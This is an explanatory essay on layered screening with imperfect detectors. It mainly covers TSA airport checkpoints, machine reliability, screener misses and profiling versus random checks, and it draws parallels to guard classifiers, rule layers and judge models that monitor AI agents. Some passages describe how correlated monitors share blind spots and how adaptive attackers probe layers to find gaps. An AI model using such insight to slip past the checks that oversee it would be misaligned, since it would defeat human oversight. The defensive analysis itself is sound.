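# Layered screening with imperfect detectors: airport checkpoints and the safeguards around AI models

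## What is layered screening, and why compare airports with AI safeguards?

Layered screening means sending every case through several imperfect checks, any one of which can stop it. Airports are a familiar example. AI developers now do much the same with the requests people send to their models and the actions the models take on people's behalf.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, describes in a flyer the checks a passenger on a US flight goes through (TSA, 2019). The government compares her name with its watchlists before she travels. Dog teams and police patrol the airport, which is also under video surveillance. An officer verifies her identity and boarding pass, and machines examine her and her bags.

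When a user types a prompt to a chatbot, a guard classifier may check it first. This is a separate model that flags harmful prompts or responses. The chatbot may refuse to answer, and a second guard classifier may check any answer before the user sees it. If the chatbot's model is working as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools instead of only replying, a developer can add two more checks on each action. A rule layer blocks actions that match a fixed set of text patterns, without using a model. A judge model, which is a general language model, approves or blocks each action the agent proposes.

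A *layer* is one check (a machine, a rule, a model or a person) that can stop a threat by itself. A *stack* is all the layers that a case must pass.

### Misses, false alarms and multiplication

A screening layer's *miss rate* is the share of real threats it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. The two rates are shares of different groups, so you can't calculate one from the other.

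The two rates are still linked, because most detectors produce a score and somebody has to choose the *detection threshold*, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer threats but flag more harmless cases. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that alarms on everybody misses nothing. A committee of the National Academies reviewed explosives detection at US airports soon after the attacks of September 2001. It found that certification tests measured both rates, but that "alarm resolution and frequency of false alarms need improvement". Alarm resolution is the step in which a person or a second check decides whether an alarm was real.

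Suppose 1,000 real threats arrive at a stack of two layers, each with a miss rate of 10%. The first layer lets 100 through. If the second layer misses 10% of those 100, then 10 threats pass both. The *joint miss rate*, the share of real threats that every layer lets through, is then 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Stacking is appealing because two mediocre checks can together miss as few threats as one very good check.

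But the second layer's 10% miss rate is an average over all 1,000 threats, and it screens only the 100 that the first layer missed, which may well be the difficult ones. If the second layer misses 40 of them, the joint miss rate is 4%, four times the result of multiplication, even though each layer alone would still miss 10% of all threats. If it misses all 100, it has added nothing. A second layer that is good at what the first is bad at could instead catch all 100. Multiplication gives the right answer only under *independence*, which means that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely.

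With more layers the gap becomes enormous. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten. Nothing about any single technique differs between the two cases, so no amount of testing the techniques one by one would reveal which case we are in. (Dung and Mai are writing about ways of training models to be safe, not about checks around a deployed model, but the arithmetic carries over.)

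*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the same condition for attacks on AI systems, and adds that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". That criticism seems fair, and it applies to airports too. When do imperfect layers together give as much protection as multiplying their miss rates would suggest?

### Why nearly all alarms are false

False alarms need to be counted separately because real threats are rare. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real threats, is tiny at an airport.

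Firearms are a comparatively common find at checkpoints, so they give a rough sense of scale. TSA (2025) reported that its officers intercepted 6,678 of them in 2024. In another release, TSA (2025) reported screening about 904 million people that year, which works out to one intercepted firearm for every 135,370 travellers. This rate counts only the firearms that officers found, because nobody knows how many people carried one.

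On 29 November 2026, the Sunday after Thanksgiving, more than 3 million people passed through TSA checkpoints, making it one of the ten busiest days in the agency's history (Silverman, 2026, *Trump admin takes Thanksgiving travel victory lap after FAA outage*). At the 2024 rate, officers would have found about 22 firearms that day. Suppose, to use a round number, that 30 of 3 million passengers carry something dangerous, and that every passenger goes through one detector with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Both rates are invented for illustration.

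| | Real threats | Harmless passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 27 | 59,999 |
| No alarm | 3 | 2,939,971 |
| Total | 30 | 2,999,970 |

The detector catches nine threats in ten, but only about one alarm in 2,200 is genuine. Reducing misses barely helps, because even if the detector caught all 30 threats, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps much more, but even at 0.1%, a twentieth of the current rate, false alarms would outnumber real ones by more than a hundred to one. For bombs, which are far rarer than guns, an even smaller share of alarms would be genuine.

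Almost all the alarms are false, so an officer who cleared every one without checking would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The same applies to alarms from a guard classifier if harmful prompts make up a similarly small share of what users type.

Adding a layer can increase the number of false alarms that later checks must resolve. If two layers each flag 2% of harmless passengers, independently, and either layer can stop a passenger, together they flag just under 4%, or about 119,000 people on that Sunday. Operators cannot turn them all away, so they rely on alarm resolution and on secondary screening, a slower, closer check given only to cases selected by an earlier layer or at random. But a second look can also clear a passenger whom the machine was right to flag. The threat then gets through, and the machine's miss rate does not include it because the machine detected it.

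### Trenches, reactors and cheese

The strategy is usually called defence in depth, and the military used it first. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe it as delaying an opponent with several lines of defence instead of one strong line. In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, credits the idea to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built connected systems of trenches.

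Nuclear engineers borrowed the language. At Hanford, where the Manhattan Project made plutonium for the first atomic bombs, they feared a reactor catastrophe and set up "lines of defense" that included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup to the backup shutdown system. Wellock apparently dates the first nuclear use of "defense in depth" to 1958, and traces its application to civilian reactors to a 1965 letter from Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

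Drouin and colleagues explain the logic with a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to all fail at once than one engine is to fail, however much effort goes into perfecting that one. This is redundancy. Adding diversity, by using engines of different types, makes total failure less likely still because the engines' failures are more independent, whereas four identical engines running on the same contaminated fuel will stop together.

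In the other common picture, Swiss cheese, each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The picture came out of psychology. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, was working on a book in 1987 when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall came to stay. The two sketched the first version on a napkin in a pub, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020). Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason published the simplified drawing in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 for doctors, who knew less about human error research than people in aviation or nuclear power did.

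*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on the model's use in medicine, describes holes that open and close at random. If the holes in each slice did so regardless of the others, the layers would be independent and their miss rates could be multiplied. Reason's earlier drawings suggest that the layers may not be independent. The first layers in those drawings are managers, whose decisions about training, maintenance and resources affect the defences at the other end, so one bad maintenance budget could open holes in several slices at once.

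### How TSA came to advertise 20 layers

US aviation security already had several layers before TSA was created. The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, listed seven in *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*: intelligence, passenger prescreening, airport access control, checkpoint screening, checked-baggage screening, cargo screening and on-board security. At the Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004), the staff reported that the hijackers had evaded or defeated four of these layers. Of the other three, they set aside baggage and cargo screening as irrelevant to the plot and were still investigating access control.

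The staff also reported that many insiders took the absence of any bombing or hijacking of a US airliner in over a decade as confirmation that screening worked, even though government auditors had been documenting serious weaknesses at checkpoints for twenty years. That record was weak evidence, because the base rate of attacks was so low that even a poor stack could easily have gone a decade without one.

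In its final report, the 9/11 Commission (2004) wanted to keep more than one layer of screening, each "effective in its own right". It also wanted TSA to be able to tell Congress how reliable each layer was, which was in effect a request for miss rates.

In its blog post *Layers of Security* (2008), TSA said that each passenger who boards a flight is subject to "up to 20 of these layers". They include intelligence work, no-fly lists, patrols, behaviour detection officers, document checkers, dogs, baggage screening, checks on airport employees, air marshals, armed pilots, hardened cockpit doors and passengers' vigilance. TSA counts the whole checkpoint as one layer, although it contains several by the definition used here. Some other layers cover only some flights. For example, inspectors screen aircraft at random, and even a perfect check on one plane in ten would miss nine threats in ten.

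TSA claimed on its web page *Layers of Security*, from the same period, that each layer alone can stop an attack and that in combination "their security value is multiplied". PBS NewsHour's *Airline Safety* (2009) reported, after an attempted attack on a flight to Detroit, that the agency had made the same claim to government auditors.

The blog post compares the layers to the combination of a lock, and TSA's video page, *Inside Look*, compares them to a "very complex combination safe". Both comparisons assume that the layers are independent. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations because it is designed so that knowing one digit doesn't help a thief find the next. Finding out whether a document check, an X-ray image and a tired officer are also independent requires measurement.

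### Attackers and accidents

So far, "threat" has covered both deliberate attempts to get past screening and failures that nobody intends. The deliberate attempts come from people such as a passenger with a hidden weapon or a user who wants a chatbot's help with something dangerous. An unintended failure may occur when an AI agent misreads an instruction and starts deleting the wrong files, and a rule layer or a judge model has to stop that too.

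For unintended failures, a miss rate measured on a fair sample of past cases is a reasonable guide to future ones, at least while the work stays similar. It is no longer a reasonable guide against an *adaptive attacker*, someone who studies the layers and changes method to get past them, because the attacker chooses the cases. The 9/11 Commission wrote that "terrorists study and exploit America's vulnerabilities", and its staff found that al Qaeda's agents had observed the aviation system first hand. A 10% miss rate is much less reassuring when someone is searching for the cases that get missed, and a joint miss rate of 1% is even less reassuring if that person can find one such case and use it again.

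Nuclear regulators have encountered this difference. In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire observes that engineers have plenty of guidance on defence in depth against accidents but none on providing independent levels of defence against intruders. Gregoire argues that the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and all need a response. For example, a fence and an alarm both fail if the guards do not come.

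Independence also matters where there are no attackers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI systems write, defend and test. If similar models do all three jobs, they share blind spots, so the builder can introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never looks for. Defence in depth depends on independence, according to the paper, and a pipeline of near-identical models may have little of it.

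AI developers have adopted the strategy regardless. Dung and Mai point out that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth against the misuse of its models, and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. Airports have a longer record with it, including decades of covert tests, in which staff face a simulated threat without being told. But a covert test normally ends at the first layer that catches the tester, so it doesn't show whether later layers would have caught the same threat. An AI developer can run the same set of cases through every layer separately and count how many get past them all. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) applies this method to agents' actions to test whether rule layers and judge models fail independently.

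## What does each checkpoint machine detect, and what does it miss?

A checkpoint machine senses a physical property, such as how an object disturbs a magnetic field or absorbs X-rays, and software or an officer infers from it whether a threat is present. Even a machine that works perfectly will miss a threat that lacks that property. Machines that sense different properties should therefore miss different threats.

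The public can't look up how often each machine misses a threat. TSA sets standards for which items each type of machine must detect, how often it must detect them, and how often it may raise a false alarm. These standards are classified, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's public reports do describe how the machines work and some of their general limits.

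### From the metal detector to the swab

The walk-through metal detector creates a magnetic field inside an archway and sounds an alarm when metal disturbs it. Plastics, ceramics, liquids and explosives generally don't disturb the field, so the detector misses a threat that contains no metal. Its only output is the alarm, so officers have no image to interpret. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), a passenger who set off the alarm at the time could walk through again, and could usually continue if the machine stayed silent. Otherwise, an officer checked her with a hand-held wand or a pat-down.

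Body scanners are meant to fill that gap. *Aviation Security* (Lord, 2010), GAO's testimony to Congress after the attempted bombing of a flight to Detroit, describes two kinds. A millimetre-wave scanner sweeps radio energy over the passenger from two rotating antennas and builds a three-dimensional image from the reflections. A backscatter scanner makes a two-sided image with low-level X-rays. Both show metal and non-metal objects on the outside of the body, but nothing beneath the skin. They also detect objects without identifying them, so a forgotten wallet and a weapon can both count as anomalies.

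In 2010, an officer in a separate room read the body scanner's image without seeing the passenger and told a colleague at the checkpoint by radio whether to clear the passenger. TSA has since adopted software that finds anomalies and marks them on a generic figure. With either method, an alarm leads to a pat-down of the flagged area.

TSA officials told GAO that the scanners had performed as well as pat-downs in tests at airports, and took about 20 seconds per passenger instead of two minutes. However, Lord testified that it remained unclear whether a scanner would have detected the Detroit device. GAO reported that TSA approved two further detection standards for body scanners in 2016 but had put neither into effect by 2019, because no available machine could meet them.

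Cabin bags go through an X-ray machine or a computed tomography (CT) scanner. Both measure how much of the X-ray beam different materials absorb, which depends on their density and on the atomic numbers of the elements in them. Government laboratories map the range of densities and average atomic numbers that each explosive can have, and manufacturers write software that raises an alarm when something in a bag falls inside that range. Newer conventional X-ray machines show the officer a horizontal and a vertical view. CT builds a three-dimensional image that the officer can rotate, which makes overlapping objects easier to tell apart.

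X-ray machines have difficulty detecting threats whose measurements resemble those of ordinary belongings. Homemade explosives are often made from common commercial products, and GAO notes that they can be hard to distinguish from harmless gels and liquids. Widening the range of measurements that the software flags would catch more of these explosives but also cause more alarms on toiletries.

Software doesn't settle every case, so an officer also looks at the image and decides whether the bag is harmless or might contain a prohibited item. This takes training because many objects look very different in an X-ray than they do on a table, as *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* points out. Bags the officer flags typically go on to a trace test and a hand search.

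For the trace test, an officer rubs the bag with a swab and puts the swab into a machine that analyses it chemically. The National Academies committee distinguished bulk detectors, which examine the inside of a bag for the explosive itself, from trace detectors, which look for residue on a surface. A trace detector can't find a gun or a knife, and it can't detect an explosive unless the swab has picked up some residue. It can also alarm on an innocent person, since somebody who handles explosives at work may carry traces of them. If the machine alarms, TSA can call in an explosives specialist with a more precise chemical analyser.

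These machines are diverse in the way that Drouin and colleagues recommended for a ship's engines, but they back each other up only on threats that more than one of them screens for. The metal detector screens only the passenger, and the cabin-bag X-ray screens only the bag. Most swabs follow an alarm (some passengers get one because TSA has selected them for extra screening), so a swab can clear a bag that the X-ray officer wrongly flagged but can't catch one that she wrongly passed. For many threats, then, only one machine offers a real chance of detection, and the checkpoint's joint miss rate is no lower than the miss rate of that machine and its reader.

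### What was installed, and where

GAO counted the machines at US airports in September 2018.

| Machine | What it screens | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector | Passengers | 1,362 |
| Body scanner | Passengers | 949 |
| Conventional cabin-bag X-ray (two views) | Cabin bags | 2,211 |
| CT scanner for cabin bags | Cabin bags | 11 |
| Trace detector | Passengers, cabin bags and checked bags | 5,855 |

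These counts are only a rough guide to a checkpoint in 2026, especially for CT. The 11 CT units were in place for testing, and TSA planned to start deploying at least 300 more in fiscal year 2020.

Body scanners were also unevenly distributed. Every airport in the three busiest of TSA's five categories had one, but only 51% of those in the smallest category did. This gap matters even though the three busiest categories handle 98% of domestic passengers. TSA officials told GAO that every airport offers equal entry into the aviation system, and an adaptive attacker can choose among them.

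What a machine detects also depends on the age of the detection standard it meets. For the standards GAO reviewed, TSA took two to seven years to get equipment that met a new standard working in airports. In 2018, its trace detectors met a standard from 2012, and its bottled-liquid scanners met one from 2006. Machines that meet an old standard may still detect a newly identified explosive, and TSA checks this first. If they can't, the gap may last for years.

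### The trace portals

TSA's trace portals, which travellers called "puffers", were a sensible idea for a new layer that failed for mundane reasons. They were meant to check a whole passenger for traces of explosives, as the swab does for a bag. The passenger stepped into a booth, jets of air shook particles loose from her body and clothing, and the machine analysed them. This would have covered a threat that the metal detector can't sense.

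GAO describes the portal as secondary screening, for passengers who had set off the metal detector or whom TSA had selected for a closer check. A 2009 TSA blog post by "Blogger Paul" describes passengers entering the portal before the metal detector, so practice may have varied. The portal can catch people the metal detector misses if it screens everybody, but it mostly can't if it screens only those who set off the metal detector.

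TSA began a pilot program for the portals in June 2004, and bombers attacked Russian airliners later that year. Officials told GAO they had deployed the portals to respond quickly to the threat of suicide bombers. They did so without first testing the final models in airports, even though laboratory and airport tests in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that earlier models were unreliable.

TSA bought 207 portals and, by GAO's count, installed 101 at 36 airports. The blog post gives a peak of 94 portals at 37 airports. General Electric made 71 of the 101, and Smiths Detection made the rest. TSA required a portal to run for at least 1,460 hours between critical failures, meaning breakdowns that need repair as soon as possible. From January to May 2006, the General Electric machines averaged 559 hours. If a portal ran around the clock, that would be a breakdown about every 23 days instead of every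 61. TSA's chief technology officer at the time partly blamed dirt and humidity at some airports. The portals also used up filters faster than expected, which raised maintenance costs.

The same machines were available for use 98.05% of the time, just short of the 98.38% TSA required. Anyone who looked only at availability would have missed that they were breaking down at more than twice the permitted rate.

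TSA stopped buying and installing portals in June 2006. It spent more than a year working with the manufacturers on repairs but couldn't solve the problems. According to Blogger Paul, TSA decided in the summer of 2008 to phase the portals out, after spending about $29.6 million, including $6.2 million to maintain the installed units. Lord reported that TSA had withdrawn all but nine from airports by the end of 2009.

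GAO found several reasons why the tests didn't prevent this. TSA had set 157 requirements for the portals but tested only some of them, and officials could not identify which. The manufacturers had also supplied one configuration for the laboratory tests and another for the limited airport trials, and then needed more than six months to recreate the version that had passed. During that time, TSA decided to award General Electric a contract without competition.

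The airport trials had not revealed the frequent breakdowns, partly because the trials produced too little data. Suppose that breakdowns occur at random at a constant rate, and that a trial runs one machine for 200 hours (an invented figure). A machine that averages 559 hours between breakdowns would get through the trial without one about 70% of the time. A machine that averages the required 1,460 hours would do so about 87% of the time, so a trial that short could hardly distinguish the two.

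GAO concluded that TSA should test equipment in working airports before deploying it, and should keep its existing procedures until it has shown that a new machine works. Laboratory tests can show that a machine detects explosives under controlled conditions, but they give little evidence of whether it will keep running in summer heat and humidity. The National Academies committee had already described a checked-bag scanner, the L3 3DX 6000, that met the certification standards for detection, false alarms and speed but was considered too unreliable for airports. The government had bought it anyway because Congress directed it to.

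The public evidence on the portals is about their reliability and doesn't show how well they detected explosives. GAO left the detection results out of its public report because the government treats them as sensitive. TSA could not say whether the portals were more effective than its existing procedures, so nobody could have said how much the new layer reduced the joint miss rate, if at all. When a portal is out of order, it detects nothing, and the stack depends on whatever officers do instead.

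### Machines that pass and then decline

A machine that meets its requirements on arrival can stop meeting them later. In 2015, after covert tests exposed weaknesses at checkpoints, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, began investigating the causes. That year and the next, it removed a sample of trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports and tested them in its own laboratory, using a selection of explosives for the trace detectors and various bottles and liquids for the scanners.

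GAO reported in 2019 that some units of both types no longer met their requirements. They detected certain explosives too rarely, raised too many false alarms, or both. One trace detector's detection rate was much lower than required. GAO did not say how many units failed, so we know that degradation happens but not how common it is.

TSA officials blamed inadequate maintenance and said they had introduced better controls. But the agency did not test machines after installing them, so it could not tell whether the controls had worked. Officers do calibrate the machines regularly. To calibrate a checked-bag scanner, for example, an officer runs a kit of items with known densities through it and confirms that they appear correctly on the monitor. This shows that the scanner is functioning, but not that it still detects explosives at the required rate. GAO warned that a machine can pass calibration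 after its detection has degraded.

Officials also told GAO that if one layer failed, TSA could still rely on the others. But poor maintenance could weaken several machines at one airport at once.

DHS tested only these two types of machine, both small enough to move. Officials said it would not be feasible to take an installed body scanner to a laboratory or to test with live explosives in an airport. TSA agreed to review the performance of all its screening machines over time, beginning with one type by the end of 2020. It planned to examine the components involved in detection instead of measuring detection directly, which is practical but leaves some doubt about the whole machine's miss rate.

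### The officer at the screen

However good an X-ray image is, a person has to notice the threat in it, and people are bad at noticing things they almost never see. Psychologists study this by asking volunteers to search pictures for a target and varying its *prevalence*, the share of pictures that contain it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of this research, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when prevalence is 2% than when it is 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which draws on experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, among others, reports that untrained volunteers can miss 40% or more of the targets when prevalence is 10% or lower.

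People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they seem to demand stronger evidence before answering "yes", which would explain why they raise fewer false alarms too. At an airport, a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, and nobody has decided that officers should demand stronger evidence when threats are rare. People also give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies in the review found that they look directly at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, so they miss some targets because they never looked at them.

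Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing these misses. Detection did not improve when they made people slow down, had two people search together, or mixed in common targets in the hope that people would notice the rare ones too. The only method that worked was inserting bursts of pictures in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it worked at least partly by lowering the threshold.

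Training doesn't stop airport screeners from missing more threats when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues asked newly trained screeners to examine X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners were better at spotting threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain some of that carry-over, since the screeners had the most experience by then. The study supports projecting fictional threats onto images of real bags, as many airports do. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examines this method.

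However, making threats in general more common may not be enough. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used a much larger set of searches because its data came from people playing a game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They missed 73% of these ultra-rare items but only 8% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

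These figures shouldn't be read as miss rates for officers, because a player loses little by missing a bomb and has had little practice at recognising an item that hardly ever appears. But they suggest that people adjust to how often they see each kind of item, as well as to how often they see any threat. If so, an officer who regularly finds pocket knives could remain poor at finding bombs. That would also fit Wolfe's result that adding common targets didn't improve detection of rare ones.

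The effect may also depend on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the effect when people were told after each picture whether they had been right, but not reliably without that feedback. Officers hardly ever learn that they have missed a real threat, so laboratory experiments with feedback might exaggerate the problem at checkpoints. This finding comes from a single conference poster, so I would not rely on it heavily.

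Some targets are hard to see, and a second look at the same image will often miss them again. If misses were momentary lapses, a second look would act as an independent layer and cut a 30% miss rate to 9%. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, another conference abstract from 2026, reports an experiment in which people saw the same pictures twice. For one type of picture, they missed the target on both viewings 4.8% of the time, about what chance lapses would produce. For another type, they did so 17.8% of the time, well above chance.

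## What do random checks and questioning add?

A second look at the same X-ray image tends to repeat the mistakes of the first. Airports can also pick passengers at random for a closer search, or question passengers about their trips. Neither method relies on the machines' earlier results, so either might catch threats that the machines miss.

### What a lottery can catch

Suppose a checkpoint sends a random share *r* of passengers to secondary screening, which misses a share *m* of the threats it examines. Random selection stops *r*(1 − *m*) of the threats that reach it. If *r* is 8% and *m* is 25%, that is 0.08 × 0.75, or 6%. Of 1,000 threats, staff select 80 for secondary screening, find 60 of them and let the other 940 continue.

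A layer with a miss rate of 94% catches few threats, and it is expensive. On the busy Sunday described earlier, there were 3 million passengers and an invented 30 threats, of which the detector missed three. Searching 8% of passengers at random would mean 240,000 searches and would stop an average of 0.18 of those three threats, or about one extra threat every five or six such days. A better search wouldn't help much, because even a perfect one would stop an average of only 8% of the remaining threats.

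Random selection has the advantage of being independent of the other layers, because a random number doesn't depend on what a passenger carries or how tired an officer is. A threat that has got past every other layer therefore has the same chance of selection as any other. The same is true when a developer picks AI transcripts at random for people to read. The search that follows may not be independent, since it may tend to miss the same threats as the machines did, so *m* should come from tests on threats that the earlier layers missed.

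Random checks are also more likely to expose a plot when it involves a team. If each of five people has a 6% chance of being caught, and catching any one of them exposes the plot, the chance of exposing it is about 27%.

Airports can randomise where they check as well as whom they check. Los Angeles airport has used software to vary its security checkpoints and patrol routes unpredictably, according to *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication*.

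### Profiles and probing

If staff can search only 8% of passengers, choosing those who look most dangerous seems less wasteful than choosing at random. The Federal Aviation Administration, which oversaw airport security before TSA existed, tried this in the late 1990s with its Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS). The software compared each passenger's data with a secret profile of a likely terrorist and flagged the highest scorers on each flight, plus a few people at random.

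*Carnival Booth*, by two MIT students (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), makes the best-known objection to profiling. Even if the profile is secret, passengers can tell when staff single them out. A group could send its members on harmless trips, see who never gets extra attention, and choose one of them for the attack. Random selection doesn't give the group this information, because someone who wasn't selected on ten trips still has the same 8% chance of being selected on the eleventh.

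Their model assumes that a closer search catches 75% of attackers and the ordinary checkpoint catches 25%. Under a lottery, the airport stops 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25, or 29%. Under CAPS, the profile uses up six of the eight percentage points and the lottery keeps two. If the group has found a member whom the profile never flags, the airport stops 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25, or 26%. (The paper calls this a gap of four points, but its own figures give three.)

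Attackers can make only a limited number of test trips, so Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated 7,000 attacks for each number of trips under each of several invented distributions of passenger scores. CAPS did worse than choosing passengers by lottery after about four trips without a flag, and the profile contributed nothing after six. More accurate profiles made little difference to either number.

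The argument is sound, but three percentage points is a small loss compared with what a profile could gain against attackers who haven't tested it. In the same model, a profile that flags half of all attackers would stop 51% of them, 22 points more than the lottery. The lottery would stop more attackers than this profile only if more than 88% of them had probed the profile successfully. That share would be very high for ordinary criminals, but it may not be for the attackers who matter most, since the September 11 hijackers took practice flights.

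Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, add that probing can deter an attacker. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him for a closer search, which catches him 85% of the time. The ordinary checkpoint catches him 20% of the time, and no one is selected at random for the closer search. If he doesn't probe, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 41%, so he attacks. If he does probe, there is a 60% chance that he learns the profile flags him and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Probing therefore lowers his overall chance of success from 41% to 32%.

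This depends on the terrorist being alone. If he has one accomplice, whom the profile flags or passes independently of him, the chance that at least one of them escapes a flag rises to 64%. The pair then succeed 51% of the time, so probing helps them. Martonosi and Barnett respond to this kind of argument by saying that flags within a group may not be independent, because intelligence agencies may know that its members are connected. They also doubt that terrorist groups have an unlimited supply of members to test. The dispute therefore depends partly on facts about terrorist groups that neither paper could measure.

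Both papers agree that selecting people for a closer search helps only if that search detects more than the ordinary checkpoint does, which seems more useful than either side of the argument. If *p₁* is the ordinary checkpoint's detection rate, *p₂* is the closer search's, and *C* is the chance that the profile flags an attacker, then an airport with few random searches stops roughly *p₁* + *C*(*p₂* − *p₁*) of attempts. When *p₂* equals *p₁*, the second term is zero and it doesn't matter whom staff select, or how.

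According to Martonosi and Barnett, the profile flagged six of the 19 September 11 hijackers, and staff selected three more because of their travel documents. Those nine were 47% of the hijackers, a far larger share than any plausible random selection would have picked. Selection stopped none of them, because the extra screening didn't include a search for the weapons they were carrying.

The formula also shows why improving the ordinary checkpoint is so valuable. Every attacker passes through it, while only some face the closer search. Martonosi and Barnett guess that *p₁* is 20%, *p₂* is 50% and *C* is 50%, which would mean the airport stops 35% of attempts. To stop 40%, the airport could raise *p₁* by five points, if the closer search improved equally, or improve the profile enough to raise *C* by almost 17 points. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising the ordinary checkpoint's detection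 rate from 25% to 40% raises the lottery system's overall detection rate from 29% to about 43%, a much bigger difference than the one between a lottery and a defeated profile.

### How strongly to profile

An airport can combine profiling with random selection by running a weighted lottery, in which riskier passengers have a higher chance of selection. Press calculated in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that, if the government's estimates of each person's risk are perfectly accurate, the weighting should be proportional to the square root of the risk. Somebody nine times as likely to be a terrorist should therefore face three times as many searches.

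In a hypothetical crowd of 1,000 people, exactly one is a terrorist, and each of 100 people is nine times as likely to be the terrorist as each of the other 900. The terrorist is therefore equally likely to be among the 100 or the 900. Staff search one person at a time and keep no record of whom they have cleared.

- In an even lottery, it takes 1,000 searches on average to find him.
- If staff search in proportion to risk, it takes 200 searches on average if he is in the small group and 1,800 if he is in the large one. The average is again 1,000.
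- With square-root weights, it takes 400 or 1,200, for an average of 800.

Selecting people for searches in proportion to their risk is no more efficient than selecting them with equal probability, because staff repeatedly search the same innocent people. The best weighting saves only a fifth of the searches in this example.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that Press minimised the wrong quantity, the average number of searches before staff find the terrorist. Minimising that average makes sense if the terrorist keeps passing through checkpoints until he is found, but a terrorist with a bomb needs to get through only once. If the aim is to stop him on that occasion, and the risk estimates are right, staff should search the riskiest people first.

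Meng's example has 880 passengers, 220 searches and three levels of risk. The middle column below gives Meng's results. The last column is derived from the same example, assuming the attacker has got himself into the group with the lowest estimated risk, as Chakrabarti and Strauss fear.

| Who gets the 220 searches | Attacker escapes a search if the estimates are right | Attacker escapes a search if he is in the lowest-risk group |
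|---|---|---|
| Passengers chosen by an even lottery | 75% | 75% |
| Passengers chosen with square-root weights | 33.75% | 87.5% |
| The 220 riskiest passengers | 15% | 100% |

The rule that performs best when the estimates are right fails completely against someone who has beaten them, while a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of being searched performs equally badly in both cases. Meng acknowledges that terrorists might game any uneven rule and doesn't recommend strong profiling based on this calculation. If an airport can't tell whether its estimates have been beaten, a mixture of the two approaches seems sensible, with enough randomness that nobody can count on avoiding a search.

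### Watching for signs of stress

TSA also tried selecting passengers by how they behaved at the airport rather than by their records. Its programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), trained officers to look for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers sent passengers who showed enough of these signs to secondary screening, and called the police if that raised further concerns. GAO reported that about 3,000 of these officers were working at 176 airports by fiscal year 2012, at a cost of roughly $200 million a year.

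DHS commissioned a study of whether the behavioural signs used in SPOT worked. Willis (2011) described the study to Congress on the department's behalf in *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports put 71,589 randomly selected travellers through the SPOT referral process. The researchers compared them with 23,265 travellers whom officers had referred because of their behaviour. They counted a traveller as high-risk if she had a serious prohibited or illegal item, carried fraudulent documents or was arrested. Willis reported that SPOT was nine times as likely as random screening to identify a high-risk traveller.

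TSA (2011) told a member of Congress that this made SPOT "nine times more effective" than random screening and gave the programme a scientifically valid basis. But the study estimated that only one traveller in 750 was high-risk. If the ratio of nine applies to that combined figure, about 82 of every 83 referrals were still false alarms.

Nor does the ratio give SPOT's miss rate. A lottery that selects one passenger in 1,000 reaches 0.1% of the high-risk travellers. A method that selects equally few people and does nine times better reaches 0.9% of them, and so misses more than 99%. (One in 1,000 is an invented figure, but officers can only ever refer a small share of a crowd.)

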